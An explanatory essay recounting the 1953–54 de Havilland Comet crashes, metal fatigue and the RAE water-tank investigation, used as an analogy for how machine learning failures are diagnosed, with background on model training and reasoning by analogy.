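# The De Havilland Comet Crashes as an Analogy for Machine Learning Failures

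## What is being compared, and what must a reader know first?

On 2 May 1952 the de Havilland Comet, a British airliner, became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. In January and April 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one near Elba and one near Naples, and all 56 people aboard died. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the British government laboratory at Farnborough, then put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and released the pressure in its cabin until the metal gave way. The RAE concluded that ordinary flying had worn out the cabin of the Elba aircraft and, with less certainty, that of the Naples aircraft. De Havilland's redesign removed this weakness, which nobody had suspected before the crashes.

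Machine learning systems also fail in ways that surprise the people who built them, and writers on AI safety often look to aviation for an example of how to respond. None of them appears to have developed the Comet comparison in full, so much of it has to rest on argument. The facts about the aircraft are better established, and come mainly from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Lord Cohen held the inquiry with three technical assessors, who wrote him a short note on metal fatigue that is still a good introduction for newcomers.

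### Fatigue and the pressure cabin

A straightened steel paper clip won't break if you bend it once. If you keep bending it back and forth at the same spot, it snaps after perhaps ten or twenty bends, though no bend was harder than the first. Engineers call this fatigue, the cracking of a material under repeated loads that are each too small to break it alone. A metal part can hold a large steady load and still break under a much smaller one that is repeatedly applied and removed.

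Unlike the clip, which is visibly out of shape after each bend, most of an aircraft's skin springs back after every flight and looks as it did before. The damage is a crack, often at the edge of a hole, that is at first too small to see. Each load extends the crack a little, so the sound metal beside it has to carry more. Eventually the remaining metal cannot hold an ordinary load and tears all at once.

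How soon that happens depends on stress, which is the force in a material divided by the area that carries it. A bar one inch square with 1,000 pounds hanging from it has a stress of 1,000 pounds per square inch. Filing the bar down to half its area doubles the stress. According to the assessors, in every fatigue failure, the closer the stress is to the level that would break the metal in a single pull, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. A paper clip, for example, breaks after fewer sharp bends than gentle ones.

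Engineers often fit this relation with a power law, N = C / S^m, where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress, and C and m are constants found by testing the material. The exponent makes life very sensitive to stress. If m is 5, raising the stress by 20 per cent cuts the life to about 40 per cent of what it was, and doubling the stress cuts it to one thirty-second. Steel lasts indefinitely below a certain stress, so a clip that only ever holds two sheets of paper does not wear out. De Havilland built the Comet's cabin from aluminium alloys, which generally have no such limit.

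The load that mattered for the Comet came from the air pressure in its cabin. At 40,000 feet the atmosphere is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft kept its cabin at the pressure normally found at 8,000 feet. The greatest normal difference between inside and outside, which engineers on the project called P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, or nearly 1,200 pounds pushing outwards on every square foot of cabin wall. The cabin stretched slightly as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down, so each flight put it through one pressure cycle.

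The Comet's P was about 50% higher than the pressure in general use. To be economical with jet engines, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, and its structure had to be as light as possible. Both requirements raised the stress in the structure. In the wall of a plain cylinder, the stress around the circumference equals pressure times radius divided by thickness. With round figures chosen only for illustration, a cylinder with a radius of 60 inches and a skin one thirtieth of an inch thick would carry a stress of 14,850 pounds per square inch at the Comet's P. Halving the skin's thickness would double that stress.

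A real cabin also has windows and hatches. Force in the skin has to pass around each opening, and it crowds together at the corners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the result a stress concentration, a very small area where stress is much higher than around it, and contrasts the Comet's squarish windows with the rounder ones of later aircraft. Given the power law, how long the cabin lasts depends on the stress at the worst corner, and the average stress in the cabin wall is a poor guide to it.

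Even a good figure for the worst corner leaves some doubt, because structures built to the same drawings and loaded alike do not all last as long. Engineers call this variation scatter, and the assessors warned that it can be large and that only tests on several specimens will measure it. They added that most machine parts that fail in fatigue do so at low stress after many thousands or millions of cycles, and that engineers know the signs. Failure at high stress after a few thousand cycles was rare, since hardly anyone designed parts for such short lives, and it left fewer of the usual symptoms. This helps to explain why the Comet's trouble was hard to recognise.

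Metal fatigue was "unsuspected" only as a particular problem for pressure cabins. Scientists had studied it for about a century, and by 1951 aircraft makers accepted that they had to test wings for it. But according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, nobody realised until about the middle of 1952 that a pressure cabin might need precautions against fatigue beyond the ordinary strength requirements.

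### Models, and what counts as an AI failure

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer has worked out from data. A programmer could build a junk mail filter as ordinary software by writing rules by hand, such as one that sends any message containing "lottery" and a link to the junk folder. To build the filter as a model, the programmer could instead collect 100,000 messages that people have already sorted, set up a formula with many adjustable weights that turns a message into a score, and let a computer find weights that sort the messages correctly.

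Finding the weights is called training. In the usual method, the weights start random. The computer puts a message through the formula, compares the score with the human label, and calculates a number called the loss, which is larger the further the score is from the label. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over many messages, and the programmer checks the result on messages not used in training.

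The large language models behind chatbots come from the same procedure on a far larger scale. Their formulas have billions of weights or more, and they are first trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train the models further, using examples of good answers and ratings of the models' own attempts to shift the weights towards the behaviour they want.

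People choose the form of the formula, the data, the loss and the further training, but nobody writes the behaviour line by line. When a chatbot invents a court case, its developers cannot find an instruction in the program to do so. They can change the data or the training and see whether the fault goes away, or put another program around the model to catch the fault.

In this comparison, an AI failure is harmful or unintended behaviour that investigators can trace at least partly to the model. A power cut in a data centre does not count, and neither does a clerk's decision to ignore a model's correct warning. The definition includes "at least partly" because few failures are due to the model alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example, a model for deciding which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the past cost of each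 patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. This was an AI failure because the model's scores contributed to the harm. But a model that predicted costs perfectly could have done the same harm, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

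Kroll and colleagues argue that a model is one component of a system that also includes data pipelines, user interfaces, review procedures and commercial incentives. They argue that safety belongs to the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They consider good results on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) necessary but not enough to establish that a system is safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar case against treating the subject as a search for technical fixes. If these critics are right, comparing AI failures to a cracked cabin may direct attention to the wrong place. The definition of an AI failure picks out the cases where a faulty component is most likely to be the explanation, but this does not prove the critics wrong. If the Comet is a poor guide even to those cases, it is unlikely to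 be a better guide to others.

*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) summarises Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden's (1998) division of the history of safety science into three ages. The first was a technical age, concerned with safety valves, machine guards and preventing structures from collapsing. The second focused on human factors, and the third on how organisations manage safety. The Comet is a natural example of the technical age, since its structure broke and engineers found out why and changed it.

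The Comet crashes belong to the technical age more clearly by the kind of accident they were than by their date. Waterson and colleagues end that age at the Second World War, while Darby (2014), in *Right Flight*, a review of a book by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, extends it for some years afterwards. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), which covers only aviation, dates the technical era from the early 1900s to the late 1960s, a period that includes the Comet crashes. Kroll and colleagues prefer other accidents as parallels for AI, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and explain them largely through organisations and their incentives. Anyone who uses the Comet instead has chosen the kind of accident that most favours a technical answer.

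### When a feature carries over

The Comet and AI were both new and commercially urgent, and both went beyond earlier experience. Simply listing more resemblances would not strengthen the comparison, because a resemblance can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it. The philosopher Paul Bartha illustrates this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) with an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent lines do too, because the logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

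Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, in the case we know well, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which means that no feature the connection depends on is known to be missing there. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they go round the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. In a review that shares the title of Bartha's book, *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran follows the argument as it applies to Mars. Life on Earth depends on an atmosphere and liquid water, not on the number of moons, so the argument lost much of its force when astronomers found that Mars lacked both, and regained some when evidence emerged that Mars had had them billions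 of years ago.

Under Bartha's conditions, a feature of the Comet story carries over to AI only if what made it matter for the Comet is also present in the AI case.

The most obvious difference between the Comet and a machine learning model is wear. Every flight brought a Comet's cabin closer to failure, whereas a model's weights stay the same however many people use it, unless someone trains it further. This difference defeats the argument that models, like the Comet, will become dangerous with age, because the Comet failed after cracks had slowly grown and a model has nothing that corresponds to them. It does not affect the argument that a maker's test can mislead when the specimen on the test rig differs from the product that customers receive. To apply that argument to models, one would have to look for a similar gap in the way companies test them.

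The water tank test is a harder case. A burst cabin at Farnborough was evidence about a crash off Elba because both aircraft had the same basic design and had met the same kind of load, and because the wreckage showed signs of the same kind of failure. Engineers can often make an AI model misbehave again in the laboratory, but this is evidence about the original failure only if the misbehaviour arises through the same computational process as it did in use.

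A feature that passes the test doesn't prove anything about AI by itself. On Bartha's view, as Easwaran reports it, an argument from analogy can make a conclusion plausible and worth investigating but can hardly ever give it substantial support, so the evidence has to come from AI failures themselves. Easwaran also complains that Bartha leaves too much to "good judgment" in evaluating analogies. The complaint is fair and applies here, because two people can agree on every fact about the Elba crash and still disagree about which of those facts explain it.

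## How did the three Comets come to be lost?

### The decision to build a jet

De Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War and afterwards had to find a way back into the civil market. Its chief designer, R. E. Bishop, told the inquiry that it had seemed unwise to build another conventional airliner. The company had several years' experience with jet fighters and a subsidiary that made jet engines, so it aimed for an aircraft one step ahead of the current type. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, design work began by the end of September 1946. In January 1947 the state airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), and the Minister of Supply contracted to buy Comets without waiting for a prototype, which let the factory start preparing for production at once. The first prototype flew on 27 July 1949.

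Much of the later trouble began with the choice of jet engines. Jets offered a high cruising speed but burned too much fuel in the dense air where other airliners flew, so the Comet needed to cruise very high, with high cabin pressure and a light structure. De Havilland knew that no one had experience with this combination. It kept to established design methods, but it made the cabin stronger than any country's rules required and set out to test every part of its structure.

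BOAC began proving flights in April 1951 and opened the passenger service on 2 May 1952. G-ALYP flew the first service and broke up off Elba twenty months later. By April 1954 the Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or roughly ten million miles.

### Calcutta

The first of the three Comets was lost on 2 May 1953, exactly a year after that opening flight. G-ALYV left Calcutta for Delhi and flew into a severe thunderstorm. The FAA reports that radio contact ceased six minutes after take-off, during the climb to 7,500 feet, and that witnesses saw the aircraft come down in flames. All 37 passengers and six crew died.

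An Indian court of inquiry reported on 26 May, less than four weeks later. It concluded that the structure had failed in a thundersquall after being overstressed, either by severe gusts or by the pilot over-controlling or losing control of the aircraft. The court asked for a closer study of the wreckage and wanted the makers to consider giving pilots more "feel". The Comet's powered controls prevented pilots from sensing through the control column how hard the air was pushing on the tail.

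Much of the wreckage then went by air to Farnborough, where staff at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) laid it out on a hangar floor in the shape of an aircraft. *Press Visit to R.A.E* (1954), an RAE handout for journalists, describes how they worked out the order of events from where each part fell and from scratches, paint marks and smoke stains. One tailplane had broken off first, then the other, then one wing and then the other, and the fire had started afterwards. The staff found no structural weakness and told the journalists that the accident had "probably nothing to do with fatigue". They were still looking for what had set off the sequence.

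Lord Cohen's inquiry knew far more about the Comet's cabin than the Indian court had, but it still saw no sufficient reason to doubt the court's finding that a storm caused the Calcutta crash. Some later accounts attribute the crash to fatigue instead. The FAA notes that the official cause has always been the storm, but elsewhere on the same page it groups the Calcutta aircraft with those whose window corners failed from fatigue.

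The inquiry's position fits the evidence better. The tail broke first at Calcutta, whereas the cabin broke first at Elba. The pressure load on the Calcutta cabin was also light. Air pressure at 7,500 feet is about 11 pounds per square inch, so even a cabin still at sea-level pressure would have held less than 4 pounds per square inch above the outside air, under half of P. This makes a burst cabin unlikely but does not prove the storm explanation, and the Indian court never decided whether gusts or the pilot's handling caused the failure.

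### Elba and the Abell Committee

G-ALYP took off from Rome for London at 9.31 a.m. Greenwich time on 10 January 1954, with 29 passengers and six crew. About twenty minutes later, its radio message to another BOAC aircraft broke off after the words "did you get my". A BOAC navigator later estimated that G-ALYP was then approaching 27,000 feet. At about ten o'clock, people on Elba saw wreckage fall into the sea, part of it on fire. Everyone aboard died. The weather was good, and any turbulence in the clear air would have been milder than the turbulence aircraft often meet in cloud.

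Pathologists from the University of Pisa examined the 15 bodies that boats had recovered. They found injuries from explosive decompression, and burns that appeared to have occurred after death. So the cabin had probably opened in the air before fire reached the passengers. But a cabin opens in almost any mid-air break-up, so investigators could not tell from the injuries what had caused this one.

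BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. The Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation, Alan Lennox-Boyd, left the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in force. On 11 January the airline called a meeting that set up a committee under Charles Abell, its deputy operations director for engineering, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that certified British civil aircraft on the Minister's behalf. The committee's task was to decide what modifications the Comet needed before BOAC could properly ask to resume flights. To do that it had to guess at the cause, and it drew up six possibilities:

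- flutter, a dangerous vibration of the hinged surfaces that steer the aircraft
- failure of the main structure under an abnormally high load, particularly from a gust
- a fault in the flying controls or the hydraulic units that powered them
- fatigue, chiefly in the wing
- explosive decompression of the cabin, with the window panels as the main worry
- fire in the engine installation

When the committee finished its work, it still considered fire the most likely cause. BOAC and de Havilland made many modifications, some to guard against dangers that nobody had seen in practice. For example, they put steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, although de Havilland had no record of a blade failing in that type of engine.

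The committee listed both fatigue and a burst cabin as possible causes, but did not consider that fatigue might have burst the cabin. It had reason to look at the wing, because at about the time of the Elba accident, cracks had appeared near the wheel wells of a prototype Comet under test at Farnborough, after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Abell also argued that gusts load and unload a wing far more often than flying loads and unloads a cabin. Most specialists thought of fatigue this way. The RAE's handout, dated ten days after the Elba crash, attributes fatigue mainly to "gusts or bumps" and never mentions cabin pressure. De Havilland had also applied pressure to a test section of the cabin some 18,000 times, and its designers thought that this removed any doubt about the cabin.

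Abell's general argument was reasonable, but it considered the number of loads and not their size. Fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises, so a cabin that goes through one pressure cycle per flight can fail before a wing that meets many gusts, if the stress at the cabin's worst point is high enough. The committee had no reason to think the stress was that high, because everyone involved believed the cabin was stronger than it needed to be.

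### The return to service

Abell sent his results to BOAC's operations director on 17 February. Two days later the airline's chairman forwarded them to the Minister. He wrote that if no further sign of the cause emerged before the work was finished, BOAC would have taken every possible step before returning the Comet to service.

Lennox-Boyd could turn to two expert bodies. Lord Brabazon, who chaired one of them, the Air Registration Board, wrote that no definite reason for the accident had been established, but that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". His board saw no reason why passenger services should not resume once the modifications were complete and flight tests had gone well.

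The Air Safety Board, a small advisory panel under Air Chief Marshal Sir Frederick Bowhill, was more guarded. In its minute of 5 March, the board acknowledged that no cause yet found would satisfactorily explain the Elba crash. It said a gust severe enough to have broken any other aircraft would fully explain the Calcutta crash, but it could not rule out another cause "possibly common to both disasters". It still recommended a return to normal operation, reasoning that everything humanly possible had been done. The FAA's account attributes this minute to the Minister and presents the Calcutta crash as fully explained, omitting the condition in the inquiry report that the explanation holds only if the gust occurred.

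The two boards did not give wholly independent advice. Lord Brabazon sat on both, and the Air Registration Board had representatives on the Abell Committee, whose work it was now judging. Much of the advice therefore rested on the same list of six suspected causes, which made a second opinion less likely to identify a seventh. This does not mean the advice was dishonest or careless.

The inquiry report dates Lord Brabazon's letter 4 April, twelve days after the flights it was meant to authorise had begun. This must be a mistake, because Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lennox-Boyd told the House of Commons on 8 March that he had received both boards' advice. The letter also describes the modifications as unfinished and the flights as not yet resumed. It may date from 4 March, but that is only a guess.

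In the same speech the Minister announced that BOAC would resume passenger flights on 23 March, subject to flight tests. Labour MP John Rankin asked whether the decision implied a criticism, since nobody had grounded all the Comets for an overhaul after their first serious accident. Lennox-Boyd replied that he did not think so.

The first flight left on the day he had named. The navy had brought up the wing centre section and the engines only eight days earlier, and the engines had been at de Havilland's engine works for two days. Examination later cleared them and showed that the fire had started after the cabin broke up. Evidence against the committee's favourite theory had therefore already been recovered when passengers boarded again. Waiting for such evidence would have looked less sensible then than it does now, because in March nobody expected the navy to recover nearly as much of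 the aircraft as it eventually did.

Lord Cohen blamed no one for the decision and found that the Minister had been properly advised. He reasoned that only one Comet accident was then unexplained, and that neither Britain nor any other country normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained loss. Engineers had also dealt with every feature that the experts considered dangerous. The weakest part of this defence is the claim that only one accident was unexplained, because the Air Safety Board had told the Minister in writing that the cause of the Calcutta crash might not be settled.

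### Naples

G-ALYY, on charter to South African Airways, had gone through the special checks and modifications that followed the Elba crash. On 15 February 1954 engineers had raised its cabin pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above P, and the cabin had held. The Elba aircraft had passed the same test two months before its last flight. Such a test can show that a cabin is strong enough at the time, but a crack too short to cause failure during the test can still grow on every later flight.

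G-ALYY was due to leave Rome for Cairo on 7 April, but a faulty fuel gauge delayed it for a day. Engineers tracing the fault found loose bolts in the port wing and replaced the ones missing from an inspection panel. Lord Cohen was satisfied that this lapse had nothing to do with the crash. The aircraft took off at 6.32 on the evening of 8 April with 14 passengers and seven crew. At about 6.57 the crew reported that they were level with Naples and climbing to 35,000 feet. Their last message, giving their estimated time of arrival, reached Cairo at 7.05. The aircraft broke up at about 7.10, and all 21 people aboard died.

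BOAC stopped its Comet flights that night. Lennox-Boyd told the Commons the next morning that the March decision to resume them had had his "full concurrence" (Hansard, 1954). On 12 April his junior minister, John Profumo, confirmed to the House that the Comet's certificate of airworthiness had been withdrawn. That is the date usually given for the withdrawal, but Profumo said members would already know of it, so the Minister may have acted earlier (Hansard, 1954). Profumo added that the sea was 520 fathoms deep where the aircraft fell, more than 3,000 feet, and that salvage was impossible.

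With almost no wreckage, the value of the second accident lay in its circumstances.

| | Calcutta | Elba | Naples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | climbing to 7,500 feet | about 27,000 feet | at or near 35,000 feet |
| Time after take-off | 6 minutes | about 20 minutes | about 38 minutes |
| Weather | severe thunderstorm | good | cloud, but severe turbulence unlikely |
| First part to break | tailplane | cabin | unknown |

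The Comets lost near Elba and Naples were both nearing the top of their climb, in weather that should not have been a problem, and broke up too suddenly for anyone to send a warning. Their heights and times since take-off were less alike than Lord Cohen suggested when he described them as approximately the same. The pressure difference across a cabin wall grows during the climb, so a weak cabin might be expected to fail near the top of it.

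The Naples crash also made the other suspected causes less likely. If fire or a control fault had destroyed the Elba aircraft, and the modifications had fixed the problem, a modified Comet should not have broken up in the same way sixteen days after services resumed. According to the inquiry report, the similarity of the accidents and the apparent removal of many other causes were the main reasons the RAE turned its attention to fatigue in the cabin.

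The argument holds only if the two crashes had one cause and the modifications worked as their designers intended, and neither was certain. Both aircraft had also just left the same airport in Rome, which was equally consistent with sabotage. Members of Parliament asked Profumo about security there, and he would not exclude sabotage. Lord Cohen later thought it unlikely that any unauthorised person had reached G-ALYY on the ground. He gave no definite answer on the cause of the Naples crash, but found it "at least possible" that it was the same as at Elba. The government repeated that wording when it presented his findings to the Commons in February 1955, according to Hansard (1955).

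Few people outside Farnborough would have thought fatigue the likely cause in April 1954. In *Comet Questions*, the aviation writer Oliver Stewart (1954) reviewed the theories in the newspapers, including a burst turbine disc, exploding fuel vapour and sabotage. He thought fatigue unlikely because none of the lost Comets had flown enough. That was a fair objection in terms of flying hours, since the Elba aircraft had flown 3,681 hours and the Naples aircraft about 2,704, well short of the 6,700 at which the prototype's wing had cracked. But a cabin wears with each pressurised flight, regardless of the flight's length. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, and nobody had yet tested how many a complete Comet cabin could withstand.

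## How did the water tank settle the cause?

Shortly after the Naples crash, the Minister of Supply told Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, to investigate both accidents with all the establishment's resources. On 18 April 1954 Hall decided to put a complete Comet cabin through repeated pressure cycles. He had not concluded that fatigue was to blame. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, he regarded the test as one of several lines of inquiry and felt he had to study every possible cause in detail.

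### Inside the tank

Engineers normally test pressure cabins with water, as they do boilers. Compressed air expands violently when its container splits, and bursting a Comet's cabin with air would have been like setting off a 500-pound bomb. The explosion would have endangered the staff and almost certainly destroyed any sign of where the first tear began. Water hardly compresses, so its pressure drops as soon as a little escapes, and the tear does much less damage. Engineers can find where it started and usually repair the cabin and test it again.

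Filling the cabin with water on a hangar floor would have strained it with a weight that no Comet carried in flight. The RAE avoided this by building a tank around the aircraft and filling the tank and the cabin at the same time, so that the water outside supported the water inside. Pumps then raised the cabin pressure by forcing water from the tank into the cabin.

The aircraft in the tank, G-ALYU, had made 1,230 pressurised flights, almost as many as the Elba aircraft's 1,290. *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, Time magazine's report on the inquiry, describes a steel tank 112 feet long and 20 feet wide, with the wings sticking out through waterproof rubber packing. Testing began early in June. In each simulated flight, the pumps raised the pressure to P once and released it, while jacks moved the wings up and down to imitate gusts. Simulating a three-hour flight took five minutes. About every 1,000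 flights, the staff raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, or 1⅓ P, repeating the proving test that the Elba and Naples aircraft had passed.

The gusts generally added little stress to the cabin compared with the pressure. The RAE left out engine vibration, buffeting and the jolts of take-off and landing, because nobody could quantify them precisely. These loads all add to fatigue, so a cabin would probably fail sooner in service than in the tank.

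The cabin failed after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, dates the failure to 24 June. The tear began at the lower rear corner of the forward escape hatch, an emergency exit on the left side of the cabin.

The inquiry report gives the total number of cycles as 3,060 in its text but 3,057 in its photo captions. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) lists 1,231 cycles in service and 1,825 in the tank, followed by failure in a proving cycle. The proving cycle brings the total to 3,057, so 3,060 is probably rounded. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

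A more serious doubt is whether the cabin broke only because the staff were overloading it. It gave way at 10.4 pounds per square inch as they raised the pressure towards 11. But algae in the water had discoloured the metal near the edge of the skin at the corner of the hatch, so a crack had already been open there for several cycles. Lord Cohen accepted that a few more cycles at pressure P would have spread it in much the same way. Percy Walker, who ran the RAE's structures department, allowed for the loads missing from the test and suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

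### The stress at the corner

De Havilland had expected the cabin to last about 10,000 flights. A life of 3,060 flights implied that the stress at the window corners was much higher than the designers had thought. The RAE had not yet measured this stress, because there were many places to check and fitting the instruments would have delayed the test. After de Havilland repaired the cabin, RAE staff attached strain gauges to the skin near the corners of several windows, including the one opposite the failure.

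A strain gauge measures how much the metal beneath it stretches. As long as the metal springs back when the load comes off, its stress equals its stiffness multiplied by the stretch as a fraction of its length. Aluminium alloys have a stiffness of about 10 million pounds per square inch, so a stretch of 0.4 per cent means a stress of roughly 40,000 pounds per square inch. The stress is greatest at the edge of an opening, but a gauge has some width and cannot sit exactly there, so the RAE had to estimate the stress at the edge by extrapolating from its readings.

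This gave an estimate of 43,000 pounds per square inch at P, about two thirds of the 65,000 at which the alloy breaks in a single pull. Other known loads in flight added 2,700, bringing the total to about 70 per cent of the breaking strength. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 did not contradict this estimate, because it was an average over two or three inches of skin near the corner. Fatigue life, however, depends more on the peak stress. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, as in the earlier illustration, an engineer who used 28,000 instead of 43,000 would overestimate the life by a factor of more than eight.

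De Havilland considered the RAE's estimate unreliable, partly because of the extrapolation. It also pointed out that its own test section had survived a pressure of 2 P. If the stress at the corner was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2 P, about 30 per cent more than the metal could bear. The technical assessors replied that stress does not keep rising in proportion to pressure. Before the alloy breaks, its most heavily stressed part stretches permanently and passes some of the load to the metal around it. Hall's approximate calculations of the stress around an opening of that shape in a pressurised cylinder also made the RAE's estimate look reasonable. The assessors concluded that the true figure was probably over 40,000.

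Even this stress figure may have been too low for some of the metal. Wanhill and colleagues cite an engineer named Swift, who pointed out in 1987 that the gauges were on the outside of the skin. The skin bends near an opening, which would have made the stress on the inside surface significantly higher. The tank test included the effect of this bending whether or not the RAE knew about it, because the test loaded a real cabin.

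### Why one cabin was not enough

The tank aircraft had lasted more than twice as many cycles as the Elba aircraft and more than three times as many as the Naples aircraft. Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, accepted that the Elba cabin had burst but was not entirely satisfied that fatigue was the cause. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail after only about 1,000 flights if the average life of a cabin was about 3,000.

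The RAE attributed the differences in fatigue life to scatter, which can come from differences as small as slightly thinner sheet metal or a rivet that fits a little differently. Experience suggested that when stress is high, the longest-lived of a large number of such structures would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. Walker was not surprised by lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 cycles, a range of just over three to one.

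As a rough calculation, suppose that the tank aircraft was typical and that cabins last between a third and three times as long as it did. The weakest would then fail after about 1,020 cycles in the tank, or about 830 in service if Walker's allowance for the missing loads was right. The Elba aircraft's 1,290 cycles fall within the range in either case, but the Naples aircraft's 900 do so only with the allowance. However, the tank aircraft may not have been typical, and as Lord Cohen noted, a single test cannot show where in the range a specimen lies.

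Tye's argument also treats the lost aircraft as a random sample. The weakest cabins in a fleet fail first, so the first crashes are a poor guide to the average cabin's life. This makes two early failures less surprising, though in a fleet as small as BOAC's they would still have been bad luck. Walker's comparison has a weakness too, because it assumes that fatigue caused all three cabins to fail, which was the point in dispute.

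The board's lawyer pressed Walker on this at the inquiry, according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a New Zealand newspaper report. He asked whether Walker would have deduced from the tank test alone that a fatigue failure at 2,700 flying hours, roughly the age of the Naples aircraft, was probable. Walker replied, "The probability is we should not have agreed to the aircraft continuing flying." That was a good reason to ground the Comet, but it did not answer the question, and establishing why an aircraft crashed takes much more evidence than justifying a decision to ground one.

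Tye thought the tank test showed that fatigue was possible but not necessarily probable. It would become the most probable cause only if investigators were completely confident that they had eliminated every other cause. Lord Cohen adopted this as the proper approach. Most of the evidence he needed came from the seabed off Elba.

### The wreckage from Elba

Navy ships had been searching there since January, in water 70 to 100 fathoms deep, with a mechanical grab and the first television cameras used for such work. By the end of August they had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight. At Farnborough, Eric Ripley's accident investigation section sorted the pieces and fitted them together.

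The large pieces had hit the sea so hard that the staff could tell from the damage which way up each had landed. The rear of the cabin had landed open end first. The middle of the wing had landed upside down, and it was the only part that had burned. The aircraft had apparently fallen in a few large pieces, one of them on fire, which matched what a farmer on Elba had seen.

To check this, the RAE built light wooden models of the Comet at one thirty-sixth scale, designed to break near the wing, where the staff suspected the cabin had failed. They launched the models from a balloon, with the height and speed scaled down to match, and photographed the pieces as they fell. The pieces landed in much the same orientations and pattern as the real wreckage. But the staff had chosen where the models would break, so the tests could show only that a break there would account for the wreckage. The burnt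 metal provided separate support, since it indicated a fire of about three minutes, roughly the time the wing would have taken to fall from 30,000 feet.

All the main pieces had come from a surprisingly small area. The RAE reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown other large pieces clear, which might lie further back along the flight path, towards Rome. The search moved there on 6 July. The water was too deep for anything but trawling, and on 12 August an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof. The inquiry's salvage diary records five weeks between the move and the recovery, although the FAA writes that searchers found the piece within hours at the new location.

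The piece, now in the Science Museum's collection, came from the centre line of the roof, above the front of the wing. It contained two windows for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, which shows the crew the direction of a radio beacon. The RAE received it together with two parts of the left wing, which pieces of the cabin had struck. Scratches and traces of the cabin's paint ran across the wing, and fragments, probably of cabin flooring, had jammed into its joints. The pattern of marks was possible only if the wing was still whole when the pieces hit it. The cabin had therefore burst before the wing broke, while the aircraft was flying more or less normally.

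The torn edges of the roof piece showed experts which way the metal had split. They traced the first fracture to the rear aerial window and found that it had run forwards and backwards from there along the top of the cabin. They also found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole at the window's right rear corner. The hole was countersunk, meaning its outer end was wider so that the bolt head would lie flush with the skin. Swift later observed that the countersinking had left a knife edge of metal around the hole, which concentrated the stress further.

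The origin of the split was not quite certain. At the opposite corner of the same window, it ran through a crack about a fifth of an inch long that workers had accidentally made while building the aircraft. They had drilled a small hole at the end of the crack to stop it spreading. Nobody could identify fatigue there, so Lord Cohen thought the split had more probably started at the bolt hole. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy who gave evidence, doubted that investigators needed to find the exact spot. He said the stress was so high all around the corners that a mild irregularity was enough to start a crack.

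The Elba cabin first split at an aerial window in the roof, not at a passenger window. The passenger windows were also not exactly square. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives their size as 16.6 by 14 inches, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. Aerossurance corrects popular accounts, which often blame square passenger windows for the crashes, and suggests that the oval windows of later Comets may have encouraged the story.

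The story is wrong about Elba but has some basis. The passenger windows also had high stress at their corners, and several on the aircraft tested in the tank had developed fatigue cracks by the time the escape hatch failed. Lord Cohen concluded that the stress around the corners of the windows and other openings was too high for a long life.

### The other suspects

The engine damage seemed to have a single cause outside the engines, because the hubs that held three of the four turbine discs had cracked in the same places. The fourth disc had broken away and was never found. An engine failure was therefore an obvious alternative explanation for the crash, since a heavy disc spinning at high speed can cut through an aircraft. De Havilland's engine company suspected that the wing had suddenly pitched nose-down with the engines still running. A spinning disc resists being tilted, so the pitching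 would have produced a force that bent the shafts sideways.

The company tested this by hanging an engine of the same type in a pivoted frame, running it at normal speed and letting it swing like a pendulum. When the engine was swinging at nearly 180 degrees a second, fast enough to turn the wing upside down in about a second, the hub broke with the same type of damage. Unlike the falling models, this experiment could easily have contradicted the explanation. Lord Cohen accepted that the engine damage resulted from the break-up.

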